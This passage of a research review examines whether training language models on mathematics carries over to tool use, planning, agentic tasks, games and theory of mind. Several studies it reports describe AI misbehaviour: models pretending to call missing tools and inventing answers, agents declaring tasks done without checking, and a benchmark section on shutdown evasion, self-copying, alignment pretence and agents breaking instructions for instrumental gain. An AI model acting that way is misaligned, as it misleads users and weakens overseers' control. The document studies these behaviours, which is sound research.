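Two comparisons address whether reinforcement learning keeps an advantage over well-run SFT, though each has a weakness. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems as their SFT model and for the same number of updates (640). SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 55.1% against 44.0% on LiveCodeBench and 63.3% against 51.2% on GPQA. The two methods were close on IFEval, where SFT scored 68.9% and GRPO scored 65.9% or 69.7%, depending on how the reward treated formatting.

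But Ren and colleagues' GRPO run went badly, reaching only 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues' GRPO run took the same base model to 55.7% in 140 updates. Ren and colleagues caution that GRPO is sensitive to reward design and that they did not match total computation. Huan and colleagues' SFT runs were short and used a single learning rate.

Comparing the better run of each method may be fairer. Ren and colleagues' SFT model gained 17.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.2 on IFEval, averaged over three runs, while Huan and colleagues' GRPO model gained 10.9 and 0.8. Differences in testing make the exact margin meaningless, but they are unlikely to hide a large general advantage for GRPO. However, GRPO needed only an answer key, while the SFT model learned from a larger teacher model, which matters to frontier developers because they have no stronger model to copy.

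The source of the training text seems to affect how carefully a developer has to choose training settings. Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, which still uses demonstrations but trains the model on its own text. The model writes an answer, then learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked solution in its prompt. Self-distillation kept old abilities over a wider range of settings than ordinary SFT did. Ordinary SFT was competitive when the settings were chosen for both learning and retention. Even self-distillation forgot a lot when they were chosen only by the score on the new task.

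"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" fairly describes the results of many common training recipes, especially when the training solutions are short, uniform or poor. It does not hold as a general law about the two objectives, because SFT on long mathematical solutions has produced large gains in coding and science, and retuned SFT has preserved old abilities as well as GRPO did. The better-supported claim is that reinforcement learning is safer in one respect, because it rarely does serious damage to abilities unrelated to the training. There are exceptions, such as the lower scores on short Python exercises in Li and colleagues' experiments.

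Adding a third run to Huan and colleagues' mathematics experiment could separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the text's source. The base model would write many attempts at each problem, and SFT would train it on the correct ones, with fresh attempts after every few updates. Like GRPO, this run would use on-policy data, but it would not penalize failed attempts. If it preserved IFEval scores and improved LiveCodeBench scores as much as GRPO, the benefit would come from training on the model's own text. If it fell short, the penalty for failed attempts would more likely explain GRPO's advantage. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides tentative evidence that the penalty matters, since reward training achieved more than training on successful attempts in its string-rewriting experiment. But the small model in that experiment had not learned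 other subjects, so the experiment could not test forgetting.

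## Tests of tool use, planning and long tasks

After training a model on mathematics, researchers mostly use tests such as LiveCodeBench and GPQA, in which the model gives a single response to each question. In an agentic task, the request leaves out much of the information the model needs, and the model has to choose actions, read the results, recover from errors and decide when the task is done.

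*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent has to find the contracts, collect usage figures from each product's dashboard and make monthly and annual prices comparable. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the reasoning within it is sound. The agent may correctly convert every contract to a monthly cost but overlook an annual contract that renews automatically next week. It may also total the spending in the finance workbook correctly but omit subscriptions that employees put on individual cards. Ritchie and colleagues mapped one successful attempt at an office task and counted 42 tool calls, with subtasks nested ten levels deep.

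Unlike a typical agentic task, a contest problem provides all the information at the start, and nothing changes while the model is thinking. Mathematical training could still help an agent, since checking results and abandoning bad approaches are useful in both settings. It could also do harm if the model learns to always produce an answer, or to infer a file's contents instead of opening it.

### Learning to use a tool on mathematics

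The closest test of whether such skills transfer is *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also listed as *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization*. The team, mostly from the Chinese technology company Meituan, is not the NVIDIA team behind *AceReason-Nemotron*. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 base models a Python interpreter, trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematical problems only, and tested them on questions from other subjects.

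In one of their worked examples of an episode, the task is to find the largest four-digit number N such that changing any one of its digits to 1 gives a multiple of 7, then add N's first digit to the number formed by its other three.

1. The model restates the condition and decides to search downward from 9999.
2. It writes a short program and sends it to the interpreter.
3. The interpreter returns a syntax error. The model blames the quotation marks in the line that prints the result, and rewrites that line.
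4. The second program runs and finds N = 5694, so the answer is 5 + 694 = 699.
5. The model changes each digit in turn and confirms that 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7.
6. It gives 699 as its final answer.

In training, an episode earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It also earns 1 if the tool calls are in a valid format, 0 if they have minor faults and −1 if they are completely invalid. The example would earn 2. A wrong answer with valid calls earns 0, as does a right answer with completely invalid ones, so the reward gives the format of the tool calls as much weight as the answer. During training, the format score of a model trained from the base version rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and its average number of turns rose from 1.6 to 4.

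The table compares the trained models with Qwen's ordinary Instruct models. TheoremQA questions require applying theorems from mathematics, physics and other sciences, and WebInstruct covers many academic subjects.

| Model | GPQA (%) | TheoremQA (%) | WebInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B Instruct, with interpreter | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| 7B trained on mathematics with interpreter | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
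| 32B Instruct, no tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| 32B Instruct, with interpreter | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| 32B trained on mathematics with interpreter | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

Chen and colleagues report WebInstruct scores of 82.3% in physics, 80.8% in biology, 80.8% in philosophy and 79.2% in business, apparently for the larger model. The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The trained models started from base versions, so the table doesn't compare any model before and after training. The baselines also look low. The 7B Instruct model scored 51.9% on MATH-500 here, whereas Li and colleagues measured 69.0% for the same model.

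Many of the outside questions are also close to mathematics. A business example asks for the original size of a loan that a company repaid with $4.6 million after two years at 10% interest. A chemistry example asks for the pressure of nitric oxide once a mixture of gases reaches equilibrium. The model puts pressures in torr into a formula whose constant, by the usual convention, assumes atmospheres or bars. The interpreter solves the equation, and the model substitutes the solution back in, recovers the constant and declares its answer of 37.2 torr correct. This check shows only that the equation was solved correctly, not that it was the right equation. With the units converted, the reaction runs in the opposite direction, and the pressure rises from its initial 43 torr instead of falling.

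### The tool or the mathematics

The gain more likely came from practice with the tool. Giving the untrained models an interpreter lowered every score in the table, so access to Python cannot explain the improvement. The strongest clue is a run in which Chen and colleagues removed the two-part reward, presumably leaving only the reward for correct answers. The 7B model still reached 37.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 3.2% for the Instruct model, but its WebInstruct score was only 60.2%, about the same as the Instruct model's. A model can evidently learn a lot of contest mathematics with an interpreter and still be no better than an Instruct model in other subjects.

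This is still an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not train a model on the same problems without an interpreter. The mathematics training may well have contributed, since Huan and colleagues' GRPO model had no tool and gained 15.1 points on GPQA, far more than the 3.2 points that separate the 7B models here.

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared text-only training with training that used a textbook as a tool. They trained copies of Intern-S2-Preview-35B to write proofs for 4,557 exercises from mathematics textbooks. They gave one copy only the exercise and let another also open the book's table of contents, search the book and read whole sections with the solutions removed. They then tested both on BrowseComp-Plus, where a model answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents.

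The original model scored 50.2%, the text-only copy 48.6% and the copy with the textbook 51.9%. Three other copies, which received textbook passages in the prompt but could not choose what to read, also scored below the original model. The differences are small, but they suggest that any benefit came from practice in deciding what to look up.

Even when a tool is available during training, a model may get little practice using it. When Kong and colleagues rewarded only correct proofs, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the share of attempts in which the model consulted the textbook fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. The model had become good enough to solve most of the exercises alone. They then added a bonus for correct proofs that used the textbook, reducing the bonus during training, and gave less credit for pointless lookups. With both changes, the model consulted the textbook in 58.4% of attempts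 and proved 79.5% of the exercises.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the number of turns rose during training, possibly because they rewarded valid tool calls. A model rewarded only for right answers learns to use a tool only as much as the training problems require, and a strong model needs little help with most mathematical problems.

### Inventing tools

An agent also has to recognize when it cannot do what the user asks. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests that a model can fulfil only with a particular tool, which is withheld. The requests cover 296 tools. In one version of the test the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both versions, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing. A second language model marks a response as a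 hallucination if it pretends to use the missing tool, misuses the irrelevant one or makes up an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, claimed to have looked up a restaurant and gave its address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues trained this model with GRPO on GSM8K, without tools. As its accuracy on the word problems rose, its hallucination rate also rose in both versions of the test. They plot the hallucination rate as a curve but give no final figures, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The result is still direct evidence that text-only mathematical training can worsen how a model behaves with tools.

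They attribute the effect to reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning in general. To test this, they trained the same model on artificial tool-use tasks, once with written reasoning before each call and once without.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
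| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The last column shows that the model that reasoned also learned far more from the training, so the extra hallucination may come from a stronger tendency to call tools rather than from the reasoning. General damage to instruction following is a less likely cause, because the model's IFEval score fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%.

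Models with a switchable reasoning mode give a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. When the models were given an irrelevant tool, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 46.6% to 50.7%. With no tool, both models stayed below 9% in either mode. Reasoning seems to make hallucination somewhat worse, but the near-total failure of the tool-trained 7B model is not typical.

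The reward on GSM8K may explain why the model tends to answer rather than decline. Every problem has an answer, so declining never earns a reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes the same tendency on ordinary questions. If the reward is the cause, adding unsolvable problems to the training set and rewarding the model for identifying them should help.

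The habit was hard to correct afterwards without making the model worse at using tools. Yin and colleagues told the tool-trained model in its prompt not to use tools it had not been given, but the hallucination rate with no tool fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. They then trained it on pairs of good and bad responses, including pairs in which the right choice was to use an available tool. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the model's score on the tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

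### Reasoning instead of looking

An agent with the right tools can still fail by not using them. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 4,000 attempts by 19 models to repair software in SWE-bench Verified. Some agents kept planning without acting. Some issued a chain of dependent commands without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Others gave up or declared the job finished because they had predicted the result instead of checking it. A language model read the record of each attempt and scored these three tendencies from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the repair had succeeded.

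Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on this scale, and other models averaged 2.2. Models with higher scores repaired less software. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

These are correlations, and failing at a task could cause overthinking. An agent that cannot find a bug may plan repeatedly without making progress. The scoring model was not given the final outcome, but its input included error messages, which could have affected its scores. Cuadron and colleagues also found that smaller models overthink more, which fits this explanation.

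Overthinking in this sense differs from thinking for a long time. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly worse overthinking score at its low reasoning setting (2.8) than at its high one (2.4). DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the long reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this is because R1 had received little reinforcement learning on software tasks, but that does not explain why its training on mathematics left the score unchanged.

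The way the agent issued commands had a larger effect. When o1 used its built-in format for function calls instead of writing commands as ordinary text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. On another test, of multi-turn function calling, the same change raised its score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement.

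All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers trained them on different mixtures of data. The study therefore identifies one way a strong reasoner can fail as an agent, but it doesn't show that training on mathematics causes this failure. Kong and colleagues found that their model largely stopped opening its textbook, which is closer to causal evidence because they compared versions of one model.

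### Planning

Planning problems need no tools, but the model has to keep track of what each action changes. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes Blocksworld, in which the model rearranges lettered blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. It can hold one block at a time and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan is to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. A program can check every step, and a single illegal move makes the plan invalid.

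Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues built PlanBench to test language models on such problems. Earlier models consistently failed on problems with more than a few blocks, even when they wrote out their reasoning. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* used PlanBench to test whether o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, had overcome this limitation.

A model that has read many Blocksworld solutions might recall a plan instead of working one out. Researchers therefore also use Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but disguises the names of the actions and relations. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, renames the action "stack" to "act3" and the relation "on" to "pred7", so the model has to plan from the formal rules alone.

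Recent models do far better at both kinds of problem. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tests them on domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition rather than on PlanBench. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with disguised ones. GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with disguised ones, a drop of about a quarter, which suggests that familiar words still help but most of its planning does not depend on them. Some models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. In one comparison on Blocksworld, the best language model solved 39 of 45 tasks and the best conventional planning program solved 29.

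*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* attributes the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training on problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published what the training contained, and the models differ in other ways, so the result cannot show how much mathematics contributed. Controlled evidence on planning is much more limited. Huan and colleagues' gains on ACPBench may come partly from learning how to present an answer. Writing a long plan without an illegal move is a harder test, which a model is unlikely to pass just by changing how it presents answers.

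### From one environment to another

Training directly on agentic tasks does not guarantee transfer to other agentic tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four text-based environments, one at a time. The model does household chores in ALFWorld, shops on a simulated website in WebShop, pushes a box through a grid in Sokoban, and carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld. The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates for training that started from this fine-tuned model. For the environment used in training, the figure is the starting score plus the reported gain.

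| Trained in | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Reinforcement learning lowered every score outside the training environment, though it usually does little damage to other abilities when the training problems are mathematical. An agent trained in one small environment may learn commands and shortcuts that are wrong in another.

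The initial fine-tuning made score drops smaller on the environments it covered but larger on Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 38.3% to 34.0% with the fine-tuning, as shown in the table, and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. Training on WebShop lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% with the fine-tuning, but the score barely changed without it.

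Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved the other skills better than training on ALFWorld's lifelike chores, so realism did not predict which environment did the least harm. Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the Sokoban run to test whether the model had preserved more because it had learned less. The gain on Sokoban nearly doubled, while the other scores rose or fell by only about three points. They suggest instead that training transfers better when the environment gives the model more information to sort through and requires longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, since they differ in many other ways.

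Liu and colleagues tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details to half of the training episodes. For example, an agent doing household chores might read that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. After WebShop training with these details, the model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% after training without them. The 25.8% was also higher than its score before reinforcement learning. The added details also improved scores on Sokoban and SciWorld, but these stayed below their starting levels. Mathematical problems usually contain little irrelevant information, so ordinary mathematical training gives a model almost no practice at ignoring it.

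Written reasoning also affected how much the model retained. A model trained on ALFWorld without it scored 1.0% on WebShop, compared with 30.5% for the model that reasoned before each action. However, several of the models without reasoning did slightly better on Sokoban. The benefit of reasoning seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' evidence that it encourages invented tool calls, but the two tests reward opposite behavior. An agent in Liu and colleagues' environments succeeds by finding some way to act, whereas every action in Yin and colleagues' test is a mistake.

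Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research but no software engineering. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 22.2% to 31.8% on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many different tools.

The model also worked differently after training. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its software repair attempts, up from 37.5%, and its changes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task, both versions had to restructure a component that other files depended on. The original model checked only that the new functions existed, while the trained model searched for files that still used the old ones and updated them.

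The trained model improved on average but got worse on some tasks. It solved 77 software tasks that the original had failed, but its net gain on 731 tasks was only about 42, so it must also have failed around 35 that the original had solved. The broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro add further noise, and the study consists of one training run. Before the reinforcement learning, Ritchie and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by Kimi K2.6, and they give no separate result for that stage. Part of the benefit, such as a habit of checking work before finishing, may therefore have come from Kimi.

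The variety of tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the losses Liu and colleagues found. The office tasks came from 27 categories and used many tools, so a trick that worked with only one spreadsheet program would have earned little reward overall. The model was also about fifteen times larger, although it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time. If variety matters, mathematics is at a disadvantage, because its problems vary in content but nearly always involve the same kind of interaction, reading a question and writing an answer.

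### The missing experiment

No study appears to have trained a model by reinforcement learning on text-only mathematics and then measured whether it became better at repairing software or completing tasks on websites. Claims that mathematical training produces general agents depend heavily on the results of such an experiment. Mistral's function-calling result is not a substitute, because that model was also trained on code.

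Developers have little commercial reason to test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics improves software agents, because they can now train those agents directly on software tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning with automatic checks began with mathematics, instruction following and short programs, and has since moved to long software tasks. The paper also tests how well training on software tasks carries over to other coding benchmarks and to different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

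Kong and colleagues' tests of their text-only copy come closest to the missing experiment. Besides the search test, they ran it on CL-bench, which measures whether a model can learn from material in its prompt and apply it. Its overall score rose from 14.8% to 16.2%. The largest gain, from 7.5% to 12.6%, was on tasks that involve discovering patterns or simulating a system. On tasks that require carrying out a set procedure, its score fell from 16.6% to 15.5%, and the scores of the other four trained copies fell too. Kong and colleagues suggest that training on proofs rewards valid arguments rather than faithful execution of instructions. Each decline was under two points, but these tasks are the part of CL-bench that most resembles an agent's ordinary work.

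A proper test would need a model that already completes a fair proportion of agentic tasks. Liu and colleagues' model almost never succeeded in SciWorld before fine-tuning, and Ritchie and colleagues' model rarely finished an office task before its warm-up, so mathematical training could have improved either model's reasoning without producing more successes. The test would also need to record how often the model opened files, ran tests and called tools that did not exist, because a higher success rate can hide a decline in tool use. Kong and colleagues' model proved more theorems even as it stopped consulting its book, and something similar could happen on a benchmark of familiar software problems.

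## Tests of strategic behaviour and refusals

Agents often deal with people or other agents, whose choices affect how a plan turns out. Training could change a model's ability in such situations, for example by making it better at predicting an opponent's next move. It could also change the model's inclinations, for example by making it more willing to exploit a trusting partner. A test of ability is weak evidence of inclination, because a model that sees how to exploit someone may still choose not to.

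*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different developers have come to compete in similar ways but still differ in how readily they cooperate. In the last round of a repeated game, a player has no future cooperation to protect, so a purely self-interested player would stop cooperating. People typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time at that point. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated in most final rounds and cited fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning, so it seems unlikely that they had simply missed the selfish option.

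### The public goods game

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes models less generous. In its public goods game, four players each receive 100 points and simultaneously choose whether to keep them all or contribute them all to a group project. The game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all four, including any who contributed nothing. A contribution of 100 points becomes 200, of which the contributor gets back only 50.

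| Other players who contribute | Points from contributing | Points from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points leaves a player with 50 more in every row, so a player who cares only about their own score in a single round should contribute nothing. But if all four players contribute nothing, each ends with 100 points, compared with 200 if they all contribute.

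Li and Shirado tested four models that answer directly and compared them with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points with a partner who has no say. They ran each game 100 times per model.

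| Model | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contributed, public goods (%) | Average share given, dictator game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 49.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41.0 |
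| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32.1 |

The reasoning model was less generous in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude still contributed 93% of the time with extended thinking on, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without long reasoning.

The arithmetic is easy, so these differences mostly reflect the models' inclinations rather than their ability. They may also reflect how the models interpreted the question. The instructions describe the payoffs but never tell the player to maximise its points, and a model that thinks for longer may decide that the experimenter wants it to.

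Reasoning also lowered cooperation without any further training. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when Li and Shirado had it write 15 steps of reasoning first. However, GPT-4o planned the steps itself, and one of its plans ended with the instruction to "ensure self-interest", so some of the selfishness came from the procedure.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 gained 740. These figures appear to exclude the points each group was given. Every contribution creates 100 extra points, so a group that always contributed would gain 4,000, and the averages correspond to contribution rates of about 98% and 19%. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed, and they then contributed less. The instructions said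 only that future interactions were uncertain, so the o1 groups' low earnings are not clear evidence of bad strategy.

### What released models leave open

The differences between GPT-4o and o1, like the planning results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, cannot isolate the effect of mathematical training, because the models may differ in many other ways. Comparing Claude with and without extended thinking shows the effect of reasoning before answering, but not the effect of the training that taught Claude to reason.

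Successive checkpoints of one model are better evidence. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the base, SFT and final versions of seven released models on seven social dilemmas like the games above. When the model could see more of the earlier play, cooperation fell at every SFT and final checkpoint, and in six of the seven model lineages it fell further than in the base model. Most of this extra decline was already present after SFT, before the developers applied any preference or reward training, so rewards for correct answers are not needed to explain most of the effect. The developers did not train on mathematics alone, so the comparison cannot show what mathematics contributed.

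Researchers have also tested for instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, which would help a model achieve almost any other goal. Rewarding a model for results might encourage it to pursue them. *InstrumentalEval* is a benchmark of 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies it to OLMo-3 checkpoints from RLVR training. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the benchmark's Instrumental Rate counts those that score at least 0.5.

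Using checkpoints avoids the main problem with comparing o1 and GPT-4o. But the benchmark measures what a model writes, and a model that describes how a system might avoid shutdown would not necessarily try to avoid it. The rate also depends on the judge, so the study measures how often two judge models agree.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured actions instead, by giving ten models realistic, low-stakes command-line tasks. A program checked whether the agent had broken its instructions in an instrumentally useful way. Such behaviour was rare across 1,680 runs, although most models showed it at least occasionally. Two Gemini models produced 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. This concentration suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the model and the situation, so a general effect of reasoning training is less likely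 to explain all of it.

### From economics problems to games

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on written economics problems and tested it on games it had not practised. They first fine-tuned the model on 868 correct solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B, then trained it with GRPO on 1,800 problems. On 300 new economics problems, its correct answers rose from 145 to 179 after fine-tuning and to 186 after GRPO.

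The main test of play measured how often the model reached a Nash equilibrium when playing against itself. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Zhou and colleagues ran each of ten games 20 times. The share of equilibrium outcomes rose from 59% to 63% after SFT and to 69% after GRPO. Two games, Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, accounted for nearly three quarters of the total gain.

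In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players not to cooperate. The trained model reached it in all 20 runs, which Zhou and colleagues count as success. Li and Shirado would have scored the same choices as a complete failure to cooperate. A higher equilibrium score therefore reflects both a better understanding of the game and a greater willingness to act selfishly.

Zhou and colleagues also had the model play ten different games against GPT-4o-mini, with ten matches of each. Its average win rate rose from 49% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance in 100 matches. One of the games was nim, in which players take objects from piles and a short arithmetic rule gives the winning move. The model, which had been distilled to solve contest problems, lost all ten nim matches both before and after training, evidently without finding or applying the rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,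 a model without long reasoning, won seven.

The training problems included repeated games and payoff tables, so the experiment mainly shows that written exercises in game theory can improve play. It does not show that algebra or geometry would do the same. The starting model reached equilibrium 59% of the time, compared with 35% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This gap is consistent with an effect of long reasoning, but the models also differ in other ways, and neither was made by training the other.

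### From games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied transfer in the reverse direction. They trained models on tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides of each game, so its opponent improved as it did. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

If a player in Kuhn poker holds the jack, the lowest card, and the opponent bets, folding loses the one chip the player already has in the pot, while calling loses two because the jack cannot win. To choose, the model has to list the options, calculate the value of each and compare them. It could learn these steps from the game, and it might also use them in a probability problem.

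One side of a game may have an advantage, so the reward needs adjusting. *SPIRAL* keeps a running average of the rewards for each side of each game and subtracts it, so a player gets little credit for winning on the side that usually wins. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, six in mathematics plus GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The SFT models learned from 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B.

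| Starting model | Before (%) | After SFT on games (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The two Qwen base models gained about ten points each, while the instruction-tuned and distilled models gained two or less. Much of the base models' gain may therefore have come from learning to work towards a clear answer. But some of it seems to depend on real competition, because training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve performance, and training against a fixed Gemini model helped less than self-play.

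Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that specific habits carried over from the games to mathematics. By their count, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of game records late in training and 71% of mathematical solutions, and expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records and 28% of the solutions. The trained model used similar methods in both settings, but it may not have learned them from the games, since working through cases is also an ordinary way to solve a mathematical problem.

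The gains in play should be read with similar caution. The 4B model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5% over six games, including three it had not trained on. But before self-play training, the base model did worse at tic-tac-toe than a player choosing random moves. Qwen's ordinary Instruct model averaged 57.6% without this game training, only slightly below the self-play model.

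Other experiments had different results on how readily such training helps mathematics. *MARO* (2026) reports gains of about 2.5 to 3.3 points in mathematics and instruction following after training on simulated social interaction. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the models still did poorly on the games themselves. This suggests that the models probably learned something more general than the games' strategies.

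Transfer from games to mathematics shows that the two share some useful skills or habits, but it doesn't show that mathematical training produces a good player. Listing cases helps with both, but a poker player also has to guess an opponent's hand from their bets, and a mathematical problem has no opponent. A model could therefore improve at the shared skills and still lose to opponents who bluff.

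### Inference about other people's beliefs

Predicting an opponent requires some idea of what the opponent believes. Psychologists call the ability to infer beliefs, desires and intentions theory of mind, and Kumar and Garrabrant hoped a safe mathematics system would lack this ability, among others. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, she will look in the basket because she doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Harder versions ask about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

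*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine released models on three collections of theory-of-mind questions. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.8% to 48.1% on HiToM, which has deeply nested beliefs, and from 70.5% to 64.8% on ToMATO, which uses conversations. It raised the score from 67.4% to 72.9% on the broader ToMBench. Gong and colleagues conclude that advances in formal reasoning do not fully transfer to social reasoning.

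Part of this result may come from the response limit, which the researchers set at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit would cut off English text. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, well above its score in either mode. Many of the apparent reasoning failures could therefore have been unfinished answers.

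De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They found that reasoning models coped better with reworded and altered versions of the tests, and attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably rather than to a new kind of social reasoning. This interpretation resembles the pass@k results in mathematics.

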